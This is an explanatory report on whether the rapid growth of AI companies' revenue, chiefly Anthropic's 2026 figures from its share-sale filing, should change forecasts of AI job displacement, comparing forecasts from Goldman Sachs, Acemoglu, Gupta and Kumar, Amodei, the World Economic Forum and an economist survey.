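# Does the fast growth of AI revenue change forecasts of job displacement?

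## The question and the measures it rests on

Forecasts of AI job displacement estimate how much paid work AI will take over from people, and by when. Many forecasters start by judging which tasks AI systems can do. AI companies' sales are another kind of evidence, since a customer who keeps paying for a product presumably has some use for it. Those sales are growing very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026).

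Total employment shows no clear break. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), but that rate makes the month look somewhat better than it was. Payrolls shrank slightly, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that unemployment fell because people left the labour force. Analysts disagreed about whether the report was strong or alarming. CBS News links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, while Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add jobs.

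Fast growth in AI revenue and steady employment would contradict each other only if revenue led to job losses quickly and in a fixed proportion. Several steps lie between a payment to an AI company and a change in employment, and the effect on jobs can shrink or reverse at any of them.

### From capability to employment

The chain has six links.

| Link | What has to happen | Revenue as evidence |
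|---|---|---|
| Capability | An AI system can do a task well enough to be useful | Indirect: customers also pay for trials and for promise |
| Purchase | A firm or a person pays for the system | Direct |
| Regular use | People or programs run the system on real tasks, week after week | Direct where the seller charges by usage, weak where it charges a flat fee |
| Labour saved | The task takes fewer paid hours, including the hours spent checking | None without further data |
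| Workers displaced | The employer turns saved hours into fewer jobs | None without further data |
| Net employment | Total jobs change, after new work and extra demand | None without further data |

How a company charges matters at the third link. Anthropic collects both consumption fees and monthly subscriptions, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Customers incur consumption fees only when they run the model, while subscribers pay the same amount regardless of how much they use it. Even metered use may not represent work that a person would otherwise have done, because a firm may use a model for tasks it never paid anyone to do.

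Use of AI can also rise without saving much labour. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the example of a model that works 99 percent of the time. If nobody can predict where the errors will be, a person may still have to check all of the output, and checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

Saving hours of work does not automatically remove jobs. Tawil imagines a financial manager who could have AI build spreadsheets and keep making the investment decisions. But the manager may still want an analyst who can explain the first draft, answer questions about it and debate the investment. When employers do cut jobs, they can do so by leaving vacancies unfilled or hiring fewer beginners, which layoff counts miss.

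The wages lost to AI may also exceed the revenue AI suppliers earn, because a firm that replaces a salary with software will normally pay the supplier less than the salary. Otherwise it would have little reason to switch. Revenue alone therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on displacement.

Tawil's list of what analysts should monitor follows a similar order: tests of capability and reliability, then adoption among early movers, then signs of whether AI is assisting workers or replacing them. He puts business spending on AI under adoption. For signs of replacement, he looks at wages and output in the affected jobs, job postings, and records of how workers spend their time.

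### Measures that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from treating different quantities as if they were the same. Anthropic's revenue, for example, can be accurately stated as several different numbers. Its run-rate revenue, which extends a recent pace of sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Ehsan explains that the company calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of consumption fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. Its recognised revenue, the amount accounting rules allow it to report for a past period, was $16.956 billion for the quarter ending in September. Four such quarters would total about $68 billion, some $13 billion less than the run-rate, because the run-rate is based on a later period and the company had grown by then. Anthropic booked $33.24 billion in revenue over the first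 nine months of 2026, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

Employment statistics describe past months, so they should be compared with revenue recognised in the same months. Comparing the $81 billion run-rate with last year's payrolls matches a pace of spending that customers had only just reached with jobs that employers filled or cut long before. The run-rate can help in guessing the near future, though Anthropic cautions in its share-sale filing that the figure is not a forecast and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

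Adding up the sales of several AI companies creates another error, because some of the money is counted twice. Companies in the model layer build general AI models and sell access to them, while companies in the application layer sell products built on those models for a particular job. Suppose a maker of legal software collects $100 from a law office and passes $40 of it to the company whose model it uses. The law office has spent $100, but the two companies together report $140 in revenue. The $100 is also more useful for a labour forecast because it can be tied to legal work, whereas the $40 alone doesn't show what kind of work the model was used for. Some companies sell in both layers. Anthropic, for example, sells access to its models as well as a coding tool, Claude Code, to which the Milwaukee Sun attributes much of the company's growth in 2026.

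Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and newspapers turn it into lost jobs more readily than any other measure. Researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that GPT-4, together with software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of more than 46 percent of workers. Tawil treats such estimates as an upper bound on disruption from the models they describe. The estimates don't measure whether any of those workers will use the system, and a worker whose tasks go faster may keep the job, lose it or be given more to do.

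Actual use of AI is a better measure than theoretical exposure, but heavy use can also leave employment unchanged. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) replaced theoretical exposure with records of what people did with Claude in 321 occupations. In the occupations with heavy use, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. These records cover only one supplier's product, and Brookings cautions that results in this field can change with the measure a researcher picks. The exposed occupations also differ from the rest in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic and in how easily people can do the work from home.

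The gross number of jobs displaced can differ from the net change in employment. Tawil describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to supervise them. Gross displacement is four jobs, but the shop's net loss is three. If the shop then lowers its prices and customers spend the savings elsewhere, the economy as a whole loses fewer than three. Employment can also rise after automation. One study of Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 found that they increased employment by 23 percent, because they used the machines to make new products. That figure excludes competitors, which may have lost jobs as the adopting firms grew.

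AI adoption can be measured by its breadth, which is how many firms or workers use AI, and its intensity, which is how much each of them uses it. The US Census Bureau asks businesses a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI. A company where one accountant occasionally asks a chatbot a question gives the same answer as a company whose software agents handle most of its customer requests, though only the second is likely to need fewer staff. Revenue reflects both breadth and intensity but doesn't separate them, since sales can double because twice as many customers buy or because the same customers use twice as much. Even Anthropic's count of customers who pay at least $100,000, which Ehsan puts at more than 11,900, up from more than 950 a year before, doesn't separate the two, because some of those customers are new and others are existing customers who spent more.

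### Amount, timing and incidence

A forecast of displacement can be wrong about the amount (the share of work that AI eventually takes over), the timing, or the incidence (which workers bear the loss). It can be right about some of these and wrong about others, such as by predicting the right amount but missing the timing by twenty years.

Fast revenue growth is mostly evidence about how soon AI might displace jobs, and a much poorer guide to how many it will eventually displace. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* finds two disagreements behind the competing forecasts, one about how capable AI will become and another about how quickly it can spread through the economy. Fast-growing sales bear on the second, because they suggest that the diffusion lag, the delay between a technology being able to do a task and its wide use for that task, may be shorter than it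 was for earlier inventions. But sales can stop growing quickly at any level, and rapid growth in one field, such as programming, would look the same in a company's total revenue whether or not other professions were about to follow.

A revenue total doesn't show which workers AI affects unless someone breaks it down by task or customer. This is a serious gap because any effect so far may be concentrated. Researchers at SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, think AI could be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data hide. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found such a pattern in payroll records. There was no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed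 peers. They do not present this as a causal estimate. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes work in a hospital lowers employment in the exposed occupation without becoming unemployed.

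### Three views of AI and work

Tawil sorts the main opinions on the future of work into three loose camps, which he calls the alarmed, the patient and the excited.

People alarmed about job displacement expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. They include the economist Anton Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Their case rests partly on tests such as OpenAI's GDPval, a set of professional tasks that take people seven hours on average. Expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, with a professional's on a subset of 220 tasks, and rated it as good or better 83 percent of the time. This group also doubts that enough new jobs will appear, because AI is improving within years and across many fields at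 once, whereas earlier machines took decades and left obvious work for people to do alongside them.

The patient group expects AI to change work over decades. It includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They point to the tasks AI still fails, its unreliability, and the time firms take to reorganise; factories needed more than forty years to make the most of electricity. In March 2026 the best system on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects that take a person several days, completed 4.17 percent of them to a human standard. Newer models have since replaced those behind both this score and the 83 percent score, but the gap between the two still shows how far a conclusion about capability can depend on the length and kind of task in the test. Many in the patient group also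 accept that customer service work will probably shrink considerably within fifteen years.

Optimists think AI will, or at least could, create more work than it removes. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan trust markets to bring this about. The economist David Autor thinks it depends on how societies use the technology, and calls his position "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible." AI would create work in much the same ways as earlier machines did. Jobs would shift towards tasks that AI cannot do, money saved in one place would pay for services in another, and cheap software would make new businesses possible. How much work results depends heavily on demand. Tawil doubts that companies would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much, and in farming, productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed.

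Some of these people have money at stake. Amodei's company sells AI, and Andreessen and Tan invest in companies that do. Their financial interests are a reason to examine their arguments closely, but don't refute them.

The alarmed and the patient disagree mainly about the pace of progress and the barriers to adoption, while the alarmed and the excited disagree mainly about how strongly and how soon AI will create jobs. Revenue growth is relevant to the dispute about pace. A twelvefold rise in one company's quarterly sales within a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers will hesitate to buy. But the delays the patient stress come largely after the purchase, when a firm has to rearrange its work around the new tool. Revenue is nearly uninformative about job creation, because an economy short of work and an economy full of new work could spend the same amount on AI. Tawil adds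 that the camps may be right one after another, with slow adoption at first and an abrupt change once some technical obstacle is overcome.

Members of all three groups signed a common statement in July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It lists Acemoglu as a supporter and Korinek as an organiser, along with Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Tawil counts as a conditional optimist. The statement had more than 200 signatories at first, including 16 Nobel laureates, and nearly 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Early signatories included executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

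The signatories hold that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that "large-scale job displacement" is among the risks. They call for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. The text gives no figure for jobs and no forecast of net employment, which helps explain why people with such different expectations signed it. One signatory, the Nobel laureate Michael Spence, cited the "high level of uncertainty about the magnitude and timing of the impacts" as a reason to prepare. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution saw the same uncertainty as a reason to hold back. He objected that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that the pursuit of artificial general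 intelligence is already directed towards displacing people from meaningful work.

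## How forecasts of job displacement are built

None of the best-known forecasts of AI job displacement uses AI companies' revenue as an input. Most include adoption speed, but usually as a round number such as ten years, or as an implicit part of a judgement about something else. Revenue can change a forecast only if it bears on a number the forecaster used, so it matters where each number came from. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the size of the effects on work will depend on three things, which are how quickly AI is adopted, how broadly capable it becomes and how quickly it improves.

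### The task-based formula

Many economists begin with tasks instead of whole jobs, and their forecasts are mostly versions of one multiplication:

*share of work displaced by a given date = exposed tasks × share worth automating × adoption by that date × labour saved*

The formula counts exposure in paid hours. Only some exposed tasks are worth automating, because AI, including setup, has to cost less than the worker's time. Adoption is the share of the work worth automating that is done at employers that use AI for it. Labour saved is the fraction of those hours that AI eliminates, after subtracting the time spent checking its output.

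In an example with invented numbers, an economy has 160 million full-time workers, and 30% of their work is exposed to AI. If half of the exposed work is worth automating, employers have adopted AI for 40% of that half by 2031, and each adopted task then needs half as many hours, AI displaces 3% of all work by 2031 (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). That equals the hours of 4.8 million workers. If adoption reached 80% by 2031 instead, AI would displace 6% of all work, and if every employer adopted it, 7.5%. Faster adoption makes the displacement happen sooner, but exceeding 7.5% would require AI that can do more tasks, do them more cheaply, or do them with less checking.

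Fast revenue growth could mean that adoption is rising faster than a forecaster assumed. It could also mean that more tasks are worth automating, since customers who keep paying presumably think so. It is weak evidence about the other two factors.

Small choices in how exposure is measured can greatly change a forecast. Gupta and Kumar (2026) describe the best-known case in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*. Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations and found 47% at high risk from computers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn then assessed the separate tasks within those occupations and found 9 to 14% at high risk across rich countries. The estimate for bookkeeping clerks fell from 98% to 35%.

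The factors also must not overlap. If a forecaster measures adoption by what firms already do, that figure leaves out tasks that firms found too expensive to automate. Multiplying it by the share of tasks worth automating would count the cost twice.

In a mid-2026 interview with Goldman Sachs, Neil Thompson of MIT gave reasons why the middle factors may stay low for a long time. An AI system might be able to handle a patient's visit to a doctor if it had all the right information, but that information is in private medical records. A system accurate enough for the job may also cost too much to run. Thompson expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and he expects a long tail of tasks to be automated only after many years or never.

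He also doubts that automating 30% of a job cuts demand for workers in that job by 30%. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets. Far more people could then do the job, so wages fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and they earned more. Multiplying the four factors gives a forecaster the amount of work automated, but the forecaster still has to estimate what happens to the people who did that work.

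### Acemoglu's estimate of profitable automation

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate shows how much the multiplication shrinks a large exposure figure. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), uses Hulten's theorem to estimate the productivity gain for the whole economy, based on the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on each.

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* traces the inputs to Acemoglu's forecast of AI's economic effects. A 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania suggested that about 20% of US job tasks were exposed to AI. A 2024 study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, found that within ten years firms could profitably automate about 23% of the tasks such systems could ultimately do. Multiplying the two figures implies that AI would profitably take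 over about 4.6% of all tasks in a decade. Acemoglu estimated that this would raise GDP by between 1.1 and 1.6% over the ten years.

The 4.6% is a share of tasks, and Acemoglu used it to estimate productivity. It is not a forecast that 4.6% of workers will lose their jobs.

The 20% figure describes what AI could do in 2023, so testing newer models would change it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but defines exposure differently, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

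Adoption and sales data can help test whether 23% is the right figure for the profitable share. That number came from computer vision, and Acemoglu had to assume that the economics of language models would be similar. They may well differ, because a factory that wants a camera to spot its own defects may have to pay for a custom system, whereas a law office can rent a general model that thousands of other customers also pay for. If the profitable share were 50%, the product would be 10% of tasks. Revenue data can show that 23% looks too low for some kinds of work, especially programming, but can't establish the right number, because some of the money pays for work that nobody did before.

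In mid-2026, Acemoglu told Goldman Sachs that he expected limited net job losses within five years, "less than two to four percent", mainly because large employers lacked reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the general models. He thought programming was an exception because programmers can write good instructions for a model and check its output. He considered customer service and back-office workers the most vulnerable, a group of about eight or nine million people in the United States.

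If companies that build AI applications were selling fast to hospitals, insurers and retailers, that would fairly directly contradict Acemoglu's argument that products for these industries are missing. Growth that came mostly from coding tools would be consistent with it. Over 10 to 15 years, Acemoglu is less optimistic and expects larger job losses if investment keeps going into replacing workers instead of helping them. He is most uncertain about robotics, because physical tasks make up about half of the work in the US economy.

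### Goldman Sachs and the rise from 6–7% to 9%

In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (August 2025), Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, base their forecast of job displacement on how much AI will raise productivity. They examined more than 800 occupations and estimated that generative AI would raise labour productivity in rich countries by about 15% once firms had fully adopted it. From the job losses that occurred when earlier technologies raised productivity, they then estimated that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers, or 3–14% under other assumptions. The estimate was 2.5% if AI spread across the economy only in the ways firms were already using it.

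Fourteen months later, the estimate was higher. In October 2026, Briggs wrote that the transition could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The estimate was still based on a 15% productivity gain.

Briggs changed the method for converting productivity into lost jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the old method used the stock of unemployed workers, and the new one uses the flow of workers out of existing jobs. The flow is larger because unemployment leaves out people who lose a job and soon find another, as well as those who stop looking. Zhao (2026), in *5年消失25%岗位* ("25% of posts gone in five years"), a Chinese account of the October research, reports that in the past each 1% of technology-driven productivity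 growth raised total job losses by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points.

Multiplying 15% by 0.6 gives the headline figure of 9%, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives the other, 3%. With the lower rate of 0.5, the displaced share would be 7.5%, not far above the old estimate. Even 9% is well within the range Briggs and Dong gave in 2025.

A change of measure is enough to explain the rise, even though it came during the AI boom. Briggs was still using 6–7% in March 2026, in Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), and had moved to 9% by June, during a year in which Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold. Goldman's October research does discuss AI spending, but in connection with share prices. Zhao reports its calculation that customers would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications to produce the profits investors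 seem to expect. Whether they will spend that much depends partly on how fast AI saves labour costs, so the reasoning there goes from labour savings to revenue.

The 9% figure is gross, so its roughly 15 million people over ten years include workers who later find other jobs. Briggs said on Goldman Sachs' own podcast that these workers would be "reallocated to new positions", and he expects the economy to create enough jobs for them. He compares the losses with ordinary turnover in the US economy, which creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. An extra 1.5 million losses a year would raise job destruction by about 5%, and a 5% rise in job creation would offset them. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, guesses in a Goldman Sachs investment briefing that unemployment in ten years is "not going to be that different" from 4.1%.

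The ten-year transition is an assumption about adoption, and rapid growth in AI revenue is a reason to consider a shorter one. In Briggs's estimate, the total of 15 million stays the same however long the transition takes, so a five-year transition would mean 3 million a year. Briggs expected in March that a ten-year transition would raise unemployment by 0.6 percentage points, and warned that the effects would be "much larger" if job losses came early. Goldman has kept the ten-year assumption, although the share of US firms that use AI, as given in its reports, went from 9.3% in August 2025 to 23% in October 2026, on somewhat different definitions.

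### Why the losses may wait for a recession

The October research also changed Goldman's view of when in the transition workers will be displaced. Looking back over several decades, Briggs found that technology displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady during expansions. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

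Comparisons between industries give similar results. A 1% productivity gain from technology normally raised unemployment temporarily by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, and by a further 0.1 to 0.2 points if unemployment was already rising. Briggs also tracked 25 occupations that technology had hit hard, including proofreaders, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of about 25% in five years, and employment in photo processing fell by nearly 60%. The occupations lost another 4% of their jobs for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

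The 25 occupations are the worst cases, so they are better evidence of how severe losses can be in one line of work than of what happens to a typical job. Researchers also have only a few recessions to study. Factories employ many routine workers and shrink in any downturn, with or without new machines, though that doesn't explain why the jobs didn't return once the economy recovered. David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, also at Goldman, had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. They cited the common explanation that companies use recessions to lay off workers in their less productive areas.

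If this is right, firms could buy AI throughout an expansion while keeping their staff, then cut jobs years later in a recession, when they might also be cutting their software budgets. An estimate of job losses based on each quarter's AI sales would then be too high during the expansion and too low during the recession. Stable employment during an expansion would also be weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems.

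However, forecasters can use this kind of argument to excuse a forecast for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects the "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last another year, while sceptics think employers keep people on for reasons that have little to do with output. Goldman already sees job losses in a few industries, however. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) describes an analysis in which Dong called AI's effect "increasingly visible".

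Briggs found that the rate at which people left or lost their jobs rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by 3.8 points on average, while hiring fell in only 13, by 0.7 points. He therefore regards AI-related layoffs as a better early signal for forecasters than hiring plans. This fits poorly with the common view that employers will cut staff quietly by leaving vacancies open.

### A model with an explicit adoption curve

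Gupta and Kumar put adoption speed into their model openly. They score 236 US occupations for exposure to AI agents, which carry out whole sequences of tasks on their own. Each score combines the importance of a task, AI's ability to do it, and the chance that an agent can finish it without handing it back to a person. They then multiply by adoption, which follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling:

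*adoption = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here *L* is the ceiling on adoption, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *t₀* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. For the San Francisco Bay Area, Gupta and Kumar set the ceiling at 92%, the halfway point in spring 2024 and *k* at 0.85. An occupation counts as moderate risk when its score reaches 0.35.

With those settings, 70.8% of occupations in the Bay Area are at moderate risk by 2027. The share falls to 2.5% with *k* at 0.40 and rises to 87.3% with *k* at 1.20. Gupta and Kumar present this 35-fold difference as a sign of how much depends on the true speed. The formula suggests a less dramatic reading, since adoption in 2027 is about 69% in the slow case and 89% in the fast one. Bay Area scores cluster around 0.35, so a modest change in adoption moves most occupations past the threshold together. In Gupta and Kumar's own tests,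 changing the ceiling by 10% changed 2027 adoption by 10%, while changing the speed by 20% changed it by 5% or less.

Nobody knows the right value of *k*. Gupta and Kumar chose 0.85 because it lies between two other estimates. Fitting the curve to a McKinsey survey of companies gave 0.25, and a projection by the research firm Gartner implies about 2.1. Job advertisements that mention AI gave 0.13. To place each city on the curve, Gupta and Kumar used patents, venture capital and surveys, but not AI companies' sales.

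If *k* is estimated from sales, a twelvefold rise in a year like Anthropic's implies a value of about 2.5, because growth is nearly exponential early on an S-curve. That is higher than even Gartner's projection implies. Yet in the model, the Bay Area passed the steep part of the curve in 2024, and adoption there grows by only about a quarter during 2025. Both could be right if the model's adoption measure covers only how widely AI is used, while revenue also reflects how heavily it is used, or if one supplier is taking customers from others. A better estimate of *k* would still not determine the curve's ceiling.

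To turn their scores into a forecast of lost jobs, Gupta and Kumar assume that 10 to 30% of the 580,000 Bay Area workers in at-risk occupations would see their roles cut within three years. That gives 58,000 to 174,000 displaced positions, before counting new roles. They concede that this conversion rate is the least constrained number in the calculation. When they compared their scores with changes in employment between 2023 and 2024, they found almost no correlation.

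### Forecasts that rest on judgement

In 2025, Dario Amodei warned of a loss of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, but he published no formula behind the warning. He has not softened his tone since. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a January 2026 CNBC report whose headline has him warning of "unusually painful" disruption to jobs. The first year has passed without the loss he warned of, but the five-year window runs until 2030.

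As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can see which customers buy its models and what they use them for in far more detail than an outside economist can. Revenue growth supports the part of his forecast about speed. His claim that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs is much larger. Accounting, law, administration and many other fields would have to use AI heavily, and employers in each would have to choose to hire fewer beginners.

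The World Economic Forum bases its projection on what employers say they expect. It projects that 92 million jobs will be displaced and 170 million created worldwide by 2030, a net gain of 78 million, according to *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare. Together, the jobs displaced and created equal about 22% of the 1.2 billion formal jobs used as the base. These totals include the effects of economic changes other than AI, so the 92 million isn't comparable to Goldman's 15 million. AI sales could affect the projection only by changing employers' plans, and employers can probably foresee cuts in their own firms better than they can foresee jobs at companies not yet founded.

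Academic economists expect much less disruption than Amodei does. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (including AI company staff and policy researchers), 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, economic growth of 2.5% a year, and only a small fall in labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job. An ageing population would explain a fall of that size.

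The researchers also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists expected 6% unemployment in 2030 and labor force participation of 59%, down from 62.6% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 55%, compared with 59.2% if AI progressed slowly, according to HCAMag. That difference of about four points is large, but far from the end of work. The economists were far from certain, and the range for 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%.

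Much of the surveyed economists' disagreement was about how the economy would respond to AI, rather than about AI itself. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* notes that two economists could give rapid AI progress the same 20% chance and still differ radically about its effects, because they disagreed on how fast technology spreads and whether new jobs would replace the old ones. The survey closed at the end of February 2026, so its respondents had not seen most of that year's AI sales.

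### Who has revised, and on what grounds

Goldman is the clearest case of a forecaster raising its estimate, which it did by changing how it measures displacement. The consultancy McKinsey brought a forecast forward after generative AI appeared, because it had changed its view of what AI can do. It now expects that it will become possible to automate half of current work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, which *GAGI* notes is a decade earlier than in McKinsey's 2017 forecast. Acemoglu's 2024 and 2026 figures measure different things, so the newer one is not a revision of the older. Amodei has repeated his warning without giving a new number. None of them has cited AI companies' revenue as a reason to change a forecast of displacement.

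| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Gross or net | Input that fast revenue growth could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2026: up to 9% of US workers displaced, plus a 3% drag from slower hiring | 15% productivity gain × past job losses per 1% gain | About ten years | Gross | Length of the transition |
| Acemoglu, 2024: under 5% of tasks profitably automated | Exposed tasks × profitable share | Ten years | Neither; measures tasks | Profitable share |
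| Acemoglu, 2026: job losses of "less than two to four percent" | Judgement | Five years | Net | Supply of ready-made applications |
| Amodei, 2025: half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Judgement, mainly about capability | One to five years | Gross | Speed of adoption outside programming |
| World Economic Forum: 92 million jobs displaced, 170 million created | Employer survey | To 2030 | Both; net gain of 78 million | Employers' plans |
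| Gupta and Kumar, 2026: 70.8% of Bay Area occupations at moderate risk by 2027 | Task scores × S-curve | To 2030 | Gross exposure, not jobs | Steepness of the curve, but not its ceiling |
| Karger and colleagues, 2026: 59% participation in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly | Survey of economists | 2030 and 2050 | Net | Respondents' views on how fast AI spreads |

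## What company accounts show about AI revenue growth

Until late 2026, outsiders knew the revenue of the largest AI companies mainly from leaks, interviews and press statements. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission so that it could sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over false figures in such a document, so these are the most reliable figures for any large seller in the model layer, although the 2026 quarters are still unaudited.

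### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times the total for 2025.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter to $16.956 billion in the third, according to the amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts quarterly growth at about 47%, down from about 144%. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

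Bloomberg first reported third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Annualised, that is $67 billion, or $68 billion using the filed figure. Earlier run-rates confirm that timing explains the gap between these totals and the $81 billion run-rate. Anthropic's run-rate was $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), and about $71 billion at the end of September, by Ehsan's calculation. The annualised third quarter falls between the two, as expected. The gap between run-rate and booked revenue was proportionally larger in 2025, when Anthropic ended the year with a $9 billion run-rate but had booked only half that.

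The run-rate is also less reliable than booked revenue. Anthropic bases it on internal data that no outside party has verified, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ehsan adds that holidays can affect it and that it can include payments from customers Anthropic later finds broke its rules.

A forecast based on run-rate growth could vary greatly depending on which months it uses. The run-rate was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), so it grew by about 18% a month until the end of July. It grew by only 4 or 5% a month in August and September, and by 14% in October. Sustained for a year, those three rates would multiply revenue by about 7, 1.7 and 4.8. In the S-curve that Gupta and Kumar use for adoption, they correspond to a steepness of roughly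 1.9, 0.5 and 1.6. Gupta and Kumar's results for 2027 are very sensitive to steepness.

Most of the growth seems to have come from Anthropic's existing customers. Rijo puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers as a group were paying about nine times what the same group had paid a year earlier. If that figure covers every customer and the same quarter, the customers who paid $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 paid about $12.4 billion a year later, and new customers paid the remaining $4.5 billion. This split is rough because companies define the measure differently, but it suggests that use per customer grew much more than the number of customers.

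A customer who pays nine times as much for AI may not be getting nine times as much work done. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use more computing than its other products, and that 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 depended on usage. When a firm moves from chat to agents, its bill could therefore grow faster than the amount of work it hands over.

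Price cuts have the opposite effect, since they let use grow faster than revenue. Nolan reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, quarterly growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%.

### OpenAI and the two companies combined

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, so its figures are less certain. It told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the same quarter.

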